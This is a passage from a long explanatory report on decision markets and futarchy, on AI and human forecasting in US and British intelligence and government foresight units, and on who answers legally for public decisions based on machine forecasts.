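Another post, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that traders can profit by betting on how well an organisation is doing, while bad policies harm the organisation. For example, traders who expect a good year might all buy in the adopt market because they expect the exchange to cancel trades in the reject market. The adopt price would then be high partly because of the expected good year, and the bill could pass even if it were useless. Traders in the reject market could correct this, but they would have to tie up money in trades they expected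 to be cancelled.

### Why an honest expert may lose

Traders in a decision market can profit from lying, even without hidden information. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%.

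If the expert only corrects A's forecast to 70%, the manager still hires B, cancels A's market and pays the expert nothing. If the expert also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, who is less likely to finish on time. With b at $1,000, the expert then earns about $22 on average for correcting A's forecast, and loses nothing on the false forecast of B because the manager cancels that market.

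The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm were the first to formalise this problem. They proved that if a decision-maker always chooses the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every expert in a decision market.

Chen and colleagues' remedy requires the manager to give every option some chance and to divide the experts' scores by the chance she gave the option she took. Suppose she hires the developer with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An expert who honestly corrects A's forecast still earns $22 on average, because the manager hires A only one time in ten but then pays ten times as much. Pushing B from 80% to 69% now costs the expert about $31 on average, because the manager may hire B and score that forecast too, so an expert who lies loses $9 overall instead of earning $22.

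The manager pays for this in two ways. By hiring A one time in ten, she lowers the average chance of finishing on time from 80% to 79%. Her largest possible loss to the traders also grows as she makes the less-favoured option rarer:

| Chance of taking the less-favoured option | Largest possible loss (b = $1,000, opening price 50%) |
|---|---|
| 10% | $6,931 |
| 1% | $69,315 |
| 0.1% | $693,147 |

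Chen and colleagues prove that every market with these incentives must give each option some chance of being chosen. A software manager could accept a 10% chance of hiring her second choice, but a health minister could hardly accept a 10% chance of closing a hospital just to give traders a reason to forecast honestly. The proof assumes that experts consider one forecast at a time and have no other stake in the decision.

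*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how people could apply the remedy by trading ordinary contracts, with the same expected payoff, instead of using special scoring software.

The lie depends on several experts influencing one decision. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that when a decision-maker asks only one expert, she can reward that expert for naming the option the decision-maker would prefer, without having to choose at random. This supports asking one AI directly. It does not show that the AI's answer is correct, and the developer would still need to train the AI on suitable rewards.

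### Manipulation and the choice of goal

A company that stands to gain $50 million from a policy might be willing to lose $1 million bidding up the policy's price. Hanson replies that traders who expect this will sell to the company at the inflated price and push it back down. Manipulators lose money on average, and their losses attract better-informed traders. He cites laboratory experiments in which prices were no less accurate when some traders wanted to distort them.

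That defence needs other traders with enough money and attention, which small markets lack. In a yes-or-no market with b at $1,000, a manipulator can move the price from 50% to 60% by spending $223. If 50% was right, the contracts are worth about $203, so the manipulator loses about $20 on average, or nothing if the sponsor cancels the market. AI traders could protect small markets by watching for such moves around the clock, but only if the profit from correcting a price exceeded the cost of checking it.

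Manipulators may also care more about influencing headlines than policy. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) cites warnings that governments, campaigners and large traders could bet to influence public expectations, for instance about an election or a war.

The person who writes a proposal can distort the market's decision without bidding up the price. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines organisations that approve a proposal if traders value the organisation's token, a tradable digital asset, more highly with the proposal than without it. It describes ways to write proposals so that prices favour them without any matching benefit to the token's holders. The suggested defences need human reviewers, who would take back some of the power futarchy was supposed to give traders.

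Traders also have no reason to care about anything outside the official goal. Hanson recalls the proverbial Soviet factory that made a few enormous nails because its managers rewarded it for their weight. If a policy raised measured GDP by encouraging people to pay for childcare that relatives used to provide free, traders would favour it whether or not families were better off.

Hanson replies that the goal can include anything that people can judge afterwards, even roughly. For example, independent commissions could rate the beauty of city centres, and courts could protect basic rights. But the main political fight would then be over how to define welfare. A legislature that wanted a certain road could add a large bonus to the welfare index for building it, and traders would have to approve the road. Hanson would have courts strike out such clauses.

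A company can choose a measure of success more easily, because it has a share price. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* notes that a market on a chief executive's effect on the share price fits well with the duties that US law already gives boards. Hanson prefers one standard measure for governments too, and says in Overcoming Bias' *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that he would use specialised measures only for decisions too small to have a detectable effect on the standard one. A new bus lane has no detectable effect on national GDP, for example, so a city that ran thousands of markets on such decisions would have to choose a specialised measure for each.

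### Tiny markets, or a direct question

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks AI will make small markets worthwhile. He uses the term "info finance" for designing a market to answer a question chosen in advance. According to Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), he imagines millions of small markets on decisions that each matter little. No skilled person would research a question for a few hundred dollars of profit, but an AI might. Buterin expects fairly good information even from markets with $10 of trading, and says any subsidy per question would be very small.

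Under the market maker's formula, with b at $10, a trader who moves a price from 50% to a correct 80% earns $1.93 on average. That would cover the 11 cents per question that a simple Metaculus bot cost, but not one of FutureSearch's high-effort forecasts, which cost $2 to $5. With b at $100, the trader would earn $19.30 on average, enough for about four to ten high-effort forecasts. The sponsor who subsidizes the market could instead buy the forecasts directly with that money.

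Buying forecasts directly has advantages over running a market. An institution that buys four forecasts gets four answers and the reasoning behind them, while a market rewards only traders who improve the price. AI traders would also duplicate one another's research, a form of waste that Phillips of FutureSearch objects to in forecasting contests.

Alexander also says that prediction markets have been slow to offer "if" questions, partly because the organisers have to refund everyone when the condition isn't met, and partly because sports betting attracts more customers. An AI model can answer these questions without any refunds, but its answers may be bad. In the Freeciv tests, AI models did very poorly at predicting the effects of changes. A market of AI traders with the same weakness would produce bad prices too.

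The best reason to keep a market is that it can pay people for things they know but have never written down. In Hanson's example, a junior employee called Disgruntled Jones bets anonymously that the company would do better without its chief executive. Jones might never tell the company's AI this, since the boss could read the conversation.

An institution could therefore start with the machine's forecast and use the market to improve it. Suppose the machine forecasts an 80% chance that a project will finish on time. If the sponsor opens the market at 80% instead of 50%, traders earn nothing for repeating the machine's forecast. Jones, who knows that the real chance is 30%, can expect to earn about $583 by correcting it, with b at $1,000. The sponsor's largest possible loss rises from $693 to $1,609, but it would lose that much only if the project finished late after traders had moved the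 price all the way to 0%.

In a market, a vendor whose system is consistently too optimistic will also lose money to more accurate traders, whereas it would be paid regardless of accuracy if it sold its forecasts for a fee. An institution can create some of the same incentive without a market by publishing every vendor's scores and dropping the least accurate vendors.

How well a market protects against one vendor's bias depends on who the traders are. A thousand accounts running the same model would share its errors. In an ordinary prediction market, a trader with a different model or better sources can profit by betting against those errors.

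Decision markets reward dissent less reliably. Suppose a government will adopt a scheme if traders give it more than a 50% chance of success. The real chance is 70%, but every popular model estimates 40%. A dissenting trader who moves the price to 70% could expect to earn about $184 if the market's liquidity parameter, b, is $1,000. But if the other traders push the price back to 40%, the government rejects the scheme and the dissenter is only refunded. Because the scheme is never tried, its outcome can't show that the models were wrong. If the models had been too optimistic instead, the government would have adopted the scheme, and traders who relied on them would have lost money when it failed.

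A decision market with similar traders will therefore correct excessive optimism more readily than excessive pessimism. Hanson admits that supporters of unpopular proposals have little to gain, and suggests that they first try their proposals on a small scale. Adopting some rejected proposals at random would also help, because traders who disagreed with the rejection would then sometimes be paid. An exchange could also make traders disclose which models they use, and then limit the money behind each model, though traders might lie about which ones they use.

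### What the trials have found

Governments have almost no experience with markets that decide policy. Hanson helped design the Policy Analysis Market, which would have estimated trends in the Middle East under different US policies. The US government cancelled it in July 2003 after critics labelled it "Terrorism Futures".

Most of the practical experience comes from cryptocurrency organisations, whose token holders usually vote on how to spend shared funds. MetaDAO uses a system called futarchy, which replaces the vote with two markets in the organisation's token, one for passing a proposal and one for rejecting it. According to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*, only trades in the winning market go through. The pseudonymous founder, Metaproph3t, said he had not foreseen how much trouble people would have learning how futarchy works.

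Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* puts the platform's total at $2.26 million since it launched a new version in May 2024. One client, Sanctum, drew 1,648 participants over four proposals, more than Lido and Ethereum Name Service, two much better-known organisations, attracted in 2024. Some may have been hoping for free tokens, and participation at other clients was low.

MetaDAO has since become mainly a place for new projects to raise money. It launched six in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each earlier quarter, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. It also began moving part of the money available for ordinary token trading into its decision markets to make them more liquid. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* reported in July 2026 that MetaDAO's own token was worth $108 million in total, but that MetaDAO's quarterly revenue had fallen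 from $2.52 million to $556,000.

These figures show that people will use futarchy and invest in it, but not whether its decisions were better than those a vote would have produced, because nobody can observe the token's price under the rejected option. The price is also an unusually convenient goal, since it is available every second and matters directly to the people making the decision. Humans also keep some control, since any three of six key holders can remove or cancel proposals in some circumstances, according to Blockworks' summary of MetaDAO's filing.

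Optimism, which runs a network built on Ethereum, tried a more informative design in 2025. It used play-money markets to choose five projects to receive 100,000 of its tokens each, based on how much traders expected the grants to increase deposits. Its usual grants council chose projects separately for comparison. But five grants are too few to show which method is better, and the dollar value of deposits also rises when cryptocurrency prices do.

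There is even less evidence on AI traders. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated a decision market in which each program held part of the information needed for a repeated choice and learned to forecast from its scores. This is a useful model of scattered information, but the programs were simple learners with no training on text, whereas today's AI forecasters are all trained on much the same material. In July 2026, the company Umia was preparing to offer decision markets for ventures run partly by AI agents, but Blockworks Research noted that Umia had not yet published a confirmed fundraising.

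### What would settle it

A foundation with about 700 similar applicants could test whether trading adds anything. Four methods would forecast each project's chance of success with and without a grant, and each would get the same budget:

- the best single machine, asked directly
- the average of several machines built on different models
- a market in which only AI systems trade
- a market open to those systems and to people who know the applicants.

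The foundation would then award 350 grants by lottery and compare the forecasts with the results. With a lottery, hidden motives can't affect who gets a grant, and no one has a reason to lie about one applicant to help another. If the AI-only market did no better than the average of several machines' forecasts, institutions could skip the trading and buy the forecasts. If the mixed market did clearly better than both, the knowledge of people like Jones would be worth paying for.

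The lottery can't show what happens when market prices determine who gets grants. To test this, the foundation could use the market to choose half of the next round's grants, have its staff choose the other half, and secretly pay a few participants to promote weak applicants. If the market's projects still did better, manipulation would be a smaller danger than critics fear.

Researchers could test the effect of shared models sooner and more cheaply in replayable games such as Freeciv. They would give each AI trader a different piece of private information, then run the market once with copies of a single model and once with a mix of models. They would compare both markets with a single AI forecaster that had all the traders' information. If even the mixed market performed far worse than that forecaster, an institution would do better to collect what its staff know and give it to an AI forecaster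 than to build a market.

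## Forecasting in intelligence services and government foresight units

Between 2010 and 2020, US intelligence agencies paid for two large forecasting systems, found that both worked well, and made almost no use of either. The agencies can now get similar accuracy from machine forecasters for much less money. Whether they make more use of these depends on why they made so little use of the earlier systems, and several of the people involved have offered explanations.

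### Two systems that nobody adopted

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds experimental research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2010 to 2015 it sponsored ACE, the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won with forecasters recruited from the public. In 2010 it also helped launch the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on the agencies' classified network. Staff traded points instead of money, which avoided conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people had made some 190,000 forecasts by the time the funding ran out in 2020.

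*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the agencies made little use of this work. One official estimated that during the market's lifetime, its forecasts appeared in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports, the kind that agencies send to policymakers. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course to their analysts, but none of the 25 people interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from ACE's methods into a finished report.

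It was also hard to find an organization to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for all the agencies, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders thought their job was to develop new methods, not to run an everyday service.

### Were the forecasts better than the analysts'?

Intelligence reports are hard to compare with a prediction market because they seldom contain numerical probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports and posted a matching question for each on the classified market. They then asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability implied by each forecast.

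On average, the market's probabilities were 11.4 percentage points closer to what happened than those implied by the reports. For example, if a report implied a 60% chance of an event that then occurred, a market with that advantage would have given it about 71%.

The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. One reader might take a passage to mean 20% and another 70%. Policymakers who read the same passage could disagree just as much.

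Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied to a reanalysis that had cast doubt on the market's lead. Each reader had given a personal forecast before opening the report, and the probabilities they then attributed to the report tended to resemble their own forecast (correlation 0.52). The personal forecasts were more accurate than the attributed probabilities, with an average Brier score of 0.194 against 0.252 (lower is better). They were also about as accurate as the market's forecasts, although each reader worked alone.

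The traders could also choose which questions to answer and when, which a report's authors could not. The study is therefore weak evidence that crowds know more than analysts, and better evidence that the reports convey forecasts badly. A policymaker who sees only the report could be better off with a number, even if the analysts knew as much as the market.

### Why analysts ignored them

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed a group that included analysts, military planners and very senior officials. Half of the interviewees had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers asked how a new forecasting project could continue past its research stage, then sorted the answers by the obstacle each one implied.

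| Obstacle | Share of the 25 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were too difficult or slow to use | 8% |
| People did not trust a method they could not follow | 8% |

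Everyone interviewed already knew about the platforms, and many were recruited through earlier forecasting projects, so they may have been more sympathetic to the platforms than most of their colleagues. The percentages also reflect what insiders believed held the forecasts back, and they may have been wrong. Still, they saw the programmes fail first-hand and broadly agreed about the main reasons.

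Using the forecasts could even hurt a career. A market gives a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior one's, and a scored record shows which managers were wrong. A similar threat to status led some companies to close their internal markets. One former analyst said he had seen no value in the market and assumed its users were bored colleagues without "an actual job".

Self-protection is a less convincing explanation for decision-makers' lack of interest. One official said that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true unless the threshold for acting lies between the two figures. The forecasts seldom indicated whether it did, and a busy official had little reason to find out.

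Another official said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, and neither programme had gathered that reasoning systematically. AI forecasters can supply it.

But two of the AI systems' clearest advantages, convenience and written explanations, address the two obstacles that hardly anyone thought important. Cheaper forecasts don't make any office responsible for supplying them or give analysts a reason to cite them. Even with an excellent AI system, an agency could repeat the market's history if nobody is responsible for the system after the trial ends.

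### A champion or a rule

Most of the interviewees who complained of indifference thought one senior supporter could overcome it. If an under-secretary asked to see the forecasts, analysts would start to include them. One interviewee suggested putting some in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for US presidents, because every office wants its work to appear there. Another thought a few stories of forecasts changing a top-level decision would persuade analysts more than any careful study of accuracy.

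A forecasting method that relies on one person's enthusiasm can easily lose its place in government when that person leaves, a risk Britain illustrates. Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, publicly told journalists to read Tetlock's work on superforecasters instead of listening to pundits. He left in November 2020, and Downing Street has since disbanded its own forecasting effort.

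British intelligence also built a platform, Cosmic Bazaar, with a broader base of forecasters. The Economist reported in April 2021 that, since its launch a year earlier, it had attracted about 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, who had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Those figures show that officials will take part, but not whether ministers read the results. Samotin and colleagues suggest studying how the platform's design affected its use. Comparing it with the American market would be informative because the two governments have similar intelligence systems and work closely together.

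A rule requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them would last longer than an individual advocate's support. Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees about such a rule, and sixty percent favored it. One argued that putting disagreements in writing would make it harder for superiors to pick the analysis that suited them. Opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality and resent it.

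AI makes such a rule more practical, because an agency could run a forecast on the main claim of every report without needing a crowd that had already answered the same question. The rule would work best if analysts had to record their own probability before seeing the AI forecast. Otherwise, some would copy it to avoid an argument, and the agency would lose their independent judgement.

In a memo, FAS proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence run a new pilot in which the officials who receive the forecasts, from bodies such as the National Security Council, help to write the questions. The results would go into their regular briefings, and they could easily request more. The pilot would also review how the forecasts influenced decisions and how those decisions turned out, which would have been useful to know about the earlier programmes. FAS suggested RAND's forecasting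 programme as one possible host, but that programme has since closed.

### Software that argues with a draft

IARPA's later projects are designed to improve the analysis itself. Its CREATE programme, which began in January 2017, funded several systems that helped people set out evidence and arguments together. *Co-Arg* (2018) describes one that uses a formal theory of evidence to connect each conclusion to the facts behind it. Monash University's system used Bayesian networks, and the University of Melbourne's was closer to a shared online workspace.

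Co-Arg's users first had to learn the theory and how to build the diagrams. Steven Rieber, who trained intelligence analysts for years before joining IARPA, thinks such demands are why busy analysts avoid structured methods. His REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) is meant to give them similar help with almost no extra work.

DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips to improve intel*, an interview with Rieber, describes what an analyst would do:

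1. The analyst writes a draft as usual and presses a button to request comments.
2. The software looks for relevant evidence that the draft has missed, including evidence against its conclusion.
3. It also comments on the draft's reasoning, pointing out both strong and weak steps.
4. The analyst decides which comments to accept, and may become more or less confident in the conclusion.

According to IARPA's *REASON*, the programme's official page, the software should also help analysts judge which of several explanations has the most support. Rieber compares it to a grammar checker for evidence and logic. He adds that checking arguments about complicated events is harder than checking grammar because they have no similar formal rules.

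REASON doesn't produce forecasts, but it could change them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a factory makes missile parts (the figures are invented). The software finds a report of civilian deliveries, and such a report would be three times as likely if the factory did not make missile parts. The analyst's odds should fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, or about 57%. If the analyst's 80% already reflected the report, the probability shouldn't change, so the software would also need information about what the analyst had taken into account.

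IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites the case of Curveball, an informant who invented most of what US intelligence believed about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. A presidential commission found that people had discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and that word of the fabrications never reached policymakers. The case shows how much damage a missed warning can do, but software that finds contrary evidence can't make a sceptical manager take it seriously. Such software would help more if it also recorded serious objections that the analyst had rejected, so that a reviewer could see them.

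IARPA planned a first phase of 24 months and a second of 18. Proposals were due in May 2023, so the full programme could hardly have finished before November 2026. On its programme page, IARPA says an independent team will test whether the software helps analysts find valuable evidence, spot weak reasoning and write better reports, but it gives no results. IARPA also promises more accurate reports. The surest way to check that would be to have analysts state probabilities before and after they read the comments, then score both.

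*GroundWork* (2026) describes a newer tool of this kind. In one of its worked scenarios, an analyst compares two opposing judgements using a grid that shows how each piece of evidence from the same set of documents bears on each judgement. Neither judgement has good support, because much of the evidence describes conditions that both sides accept. Evidence that is equally likely under both judgements should not change a forecaster's odds between them. GroundWork's evaluation used scenarios like this one and feedback from experts, so it doesn't show whether the tool makes conclusions more accurate.

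### What the CIA has done and what it plans

Before REASON began, Rieber told DefenseScoop that machines were still a long way from writing good intelligence reports by themselves. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as made with no human involvement. There is no public information on its subject, its accuracy, or whether any policymaker used it.

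Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Most of what he announced was still to come, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). "AI coworkers" inside the agency's software will help draft the main conclusions of reports, edit them and check them against the agency's standards for analysis. They will also sort incoming material and flag trends for a person to examine. Semafor reports that Ellis expects them in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He wants officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

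The comparison with official standards is the part of the plan most likely to improve forecasts. Under those standards, analysts are already supposed to consider alternative explanations and express uncertainty clearly. An AI coworker could flag a sentence such as "we cannot rule out violence", which commits its author to almost nothing, and ask for a probability and a date. Ellis didn't say that the coworkers would do this, or that the CIA would track how accurate the answers were.

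The agency has removed one practical barrier, slow procurement. CIA Director Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said that the agency used to take up to 24 months to buy new technology and at least another nine to check its security. A forecasting system that took three years to arrive would be several generations out of date. He said the agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months and had made nearly 400 in half a year. However, analysts ignored the prediction market even though it was already running on the classified network.

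Ratcliffe and Ellis both said people would remain in charge. Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but drafting a report's main conclusions comes close to that. An analyst who starts from a finished draft may never consider a conclusion the draft omits. The agency could reduce this risk by having analysts write down their own conclusions before they see the draft.

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, has published several more ambitious ideas. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which teams of human experts and AI systems revise their conclusions as new intelligence arrives. In September 2026, the journal published two more essays. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, the former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier sets out six forms of the concept and the investments and policy changes they would need. He warns that the agencies could become obsolete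 before they realise it.

The other essay, *AI and Expertise*, by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst using a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't attend a foreign government's private meetings or watch its missile sites, so they ask an agency to observe these things and make sense of them. If the agency then passes part of that work to a machine, the policymaker is relying on the agency, which is relying on the machine. A scored record of forecasts would help the policymaker check the agency and the agency check the machine.

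Others think these plans are too timid. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* criticises agencies for using AI to speed up each stage of their traditional process, from collecting information to distributing a report. That process took shape after the Second World War, when information was scarce and only a few institutions needed the results. Forecasts fit badly into it because a probability in a printed report could be out of date the next day. A forecast that updates itself would be more current, but officials would need to know which version they had relied on for a decision.

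### Fitting forecasts into existing methods

RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) suggest a more modest approach in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*. They want to combine forecasting with the structured techniques that analysts already use, including scenario planning and red teaming, in which a group argues from an opponent's point of view. They present forecasting as a supporting discipline that strengthens these methods without replacing any of them.

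Suppose a red team argues that a neighbouring state might blockade a port. Analysts could ask what would have to happen first, such as the state calling up its naval reserves by March, and have a machine update the probability of that event every day. The red team supplies a scenario that the machine might not otherwise have been asked about. Analysts can then use the daily forecasts to see whether the scenario is becoming more plausible, which they can't learn from a one-day exercise.

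This plan addresses some of the obstacles described in the interviews. Analysts would not have to accept a rival system that made their expertise look less important, and the forecasts would appear in work they already have to do. The plan does less to help policymakers who find probabilities too technical. It also depends on analysts being willing to write questions whose answers could prove their scenarios wrong.

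### What happens when people forecast with a machine

All these plans assume that people forecast better with a machine's help than alone. Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested this in a trial in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model. Some had a model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

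Both newer assistants raised accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. Surprisingly, the badly instructed assistant helped about as much as the good one. One unusual question had a large effect on the results, and without it the good assistant's advantage over the control group rose to 41%, compared with 29% for the other. With only six questions, the exact figures are not very reliable.

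The assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, when the question was whether a mediocre model could help an ordinary person forecast. Today's assistants should give better advice, but an analyst may not add anything to it. An intelligence agency in late 2026 needs to know whether an expert with secret information can improve on an excellent model's forecasts, and when the expert should leave them unchanged.

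An agency could find out fairly cheaply whether its analysts improve on the machine's forecasts by collecting three probabilities for each question: the analyst's own, the machine's, and the analyst's after seeing the machine's. If the third was the most accurate on questions where the analyst had secret information, the agency would know that its experts were adding something there. If analysts' revised forecasts were usually less accurate than the machine's, the agency should show policymakers the machine's forecast separately.

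### Foresight units

Intelligence analysts mostly write about events in the next few months or years. Many governments also have foresight units, which look further ahead and usually work with scenarios instead of probabilities. Singapore has run a risk assessment and horizon scanning programme since the mid-2000s, with software that helps officials search large amounts of text for early signs of change. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has used text mining to find emerging topics in scientific papers. Finland's government sends parliament a report on the future in each electoral term, and a permanent parliamentary committee responds to it.

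In documented uses, AI mainly finds and sorts material for this work. This is useful because nobody can read every new paper, but identifying a fast-growing topic is different from forecasting what will come of it. A program that flags 200 emerging technologies may include all 10 important ones without helping officials tell them from the rest.

Some foresight work can almost be scored. In 2024, Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation, published *Disruptions on the Horizon*, which ranks 35 possible disruptions by likelihood and impact. The top-ranked disruption is that people cannot tell what is true. In some sense this has always been the case, and no later event could show whether the ranking was right. A narrower question, such as whether a national survey will find that trust in news has fallen below a certain level by 2028, would lose some of the meaning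 but let the unit learn from its mistakes.

Britain's National Risk Register goes further by placing each risk in a numerical band of likelihood. A government could check whether the risks in each band happened about as often as the band implies, although nobody could judge the estimate for a single rare disaster. If it gave 40 unrelated risks a 5% chance each over five years, it should expect about two to occur. Eight would be strong evidence that its estimates were too low, but one or three would be little evidence either way. The check would be weaker if the risks were connected, as a heatwave and a drought are.

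None of these organisations is known for publishing accuracy scores for its long-range forecasts. The Czech tournament described earlier is closer to a scored foresight service, but a think tank ran it and most of its questions were short-term. Foresight units have good reason to be cautious about scoring, because a unit that had to score everything might drop the strange possibilities it exists to raise. It could avoid this by scoring only its forecasts of each scenario's early signs.

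### How to tell whether a forecast changed a decision

Counting citations, as the interviewees did for the prediction market, is a poor way to measure influence, because a minister may act on a forecast that no document mentions, and an analyst may cite one only because it supports a conclusion already reached. The number of questions asked or staff logged in is even less informative, since people can enjoy a tool without changing what they do.

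A dated record would be better evidence. As in the field tests proposed earlier, officials would write down their plan and their threshold for changing it before they saw a forecast, then record their choice and their reasons afterwards. For example, a ministry might plan to keep its embassy open, set a threshold of 30% for the probability of an attack on the capital, receive a forecast of 45%, and move its staff out the next day. The record should also include whatever else officials learned in between, because a secret report with the same warning could have prompted the move.

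To isolate the effect of forecasts, an agency would need a comparison group. It could prepare forecasts for 400 policy briefings and attach them to a randomly chosen half. If officials normally changed their plans after 10% of briefings and a forecast raised that to 20%, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agency would have to exclude urgent warnings, because it could not responsibly withhold a forecast of an imminent attack.

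Such a trial would also measure some influence that the record of a single decision can't show. A forecast might lead officials to ask for more evidence, prepare a back-up plan or put off an irreversible step without changing their preferred option. The agency should decide in advance which of these responses count as influence.

It is harder to tell whether the changed decisions were better. Once the outcomes were known, independent reviewers could compare pairs of similar decisions without being told which had come with a forecast. They would have to judge each choice by what officials could have known at the time, since an evacuation can be sensible even if no attack follows. The agencies could keep the individual cases secret and publish only the totals. No such totals exist for the American prediction market, with its 190,000 forecasts.

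## Who answers for a public decision based on a machine forecast

Officials who act on a forecast have to answer for what happens next. Suppose an agency spends £2 million a year on the banks and pumps that protect a town from its river (all figures are invented). They would prevent £50 million of damage in a serious flood, so they are worth paying for if the chance of a serious flood is above 4% a year. A machine forecast puts the chance at 3%. The agency stops the spending, and the river floods the town the next winter. The agency blames the forecast, the vendor replies that a 3% chance meant a flood was still possible, and the minister says the agency made the decision.

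### What one flood can prove

The flood is some evidence against the system. Suppose officials had been 90% sure that it was well calibrated, and had thought there was a 10% chance that events it called 3% likely happened 15% of the time. After the flood, their confidence in its calibration should fall to about 64%. That drop justifies an investigation but doesn't show that the system was faulty. A dry winter would have raised their confidence only to 91%.

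A long record is much more informative than a single forecast. If the system gives each of 200 unrelated events a 3% chance, about six should happen, and 30 would show that its forecasts were badly wrong. Smaller errors are harder to find. If the true risk was 6%, the cut was a mistake, but an investigator would need about 300 unrelated forecasts to have an 80% chance of telling 6% from 3%. Floods in neighbouring towns don't count separately, because one storm can cause them all. The agency would therefore have to rely partly on the system's record on other subjects, which may be a poor guide to how well it forecasts rivers.

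Residents could learn more from the agency's files, which should answer these questions:

- Did the 3% cover one year? A yearly risk of 3% adds up to about 60% over 30 years.
- Was it the risk with the upkeep or without it? If the system relied on the river's history, its figure describes a town with working defences.
- Was it a real estimate? From a system with a 3% floor, such as FutureSearch's, the figure could mean "3% or less".
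- Where did the £50 million come from? If the damage would have been £80 million, the threshold was 2.5%, and a 3% forecast was a reason to keep spending.

The vendor can answer only for the probability. The agency chose the question, the damage figure and the threshold, so it owes the residents an explanation even if the forecast was perfect.

### Reasons and blame in American law

US agencies have a general duty to explain their actions. The Supreme Court set out the modern version of this duty in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety rules. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its action, and it must provide a reasoned analysis when it rescinds a rule. Pierce writes in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) that courts have applied some form of this duty for over a century.

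Under that standard, a flood agency would have to explain why it trusted the 3% forecast and why that risk justified the cut. Courts usually defer to an agency's predictions within its own field of expertise, but an agency that bought a forecast it can't explain has a weaker claim to that deference. Judges also look at what the agency knew when it decided, so the later flood would be weak evidence that the decision was unreasonable.

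Residents who challenge an agency's decision might not be able to get a court to review it. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review how an agency divides up a lump sum from Congress. Courts would therefore review an agency's use of a machine forecast much more closely if it repealed a flood-safety rule than if it cut a maintenance budget.

In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) considered whether officials can blame a machine for their decisions. The government had cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants. Staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had put grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT's output was yes for a whaling museum and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany.

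The government argued that any discrimination in these answers came from ChatGPT. The court replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", and found no case in which the staff had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and spared a grant. The law gave the power over grants to the agency's chair, but the court called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel, and the chair couldn't explain why some had survived.

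The court relied on free speech and on DOGE's lack of legal authority, not on State Farm, and its ruling doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning about blame would apply well to the flood case, since the agency there also chose the tool and wrote the question. But the ruling doesn't settle how much checking is enough.

### European rules and the gap for policy forecasts

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, with safeguards such as the right to contest the result.

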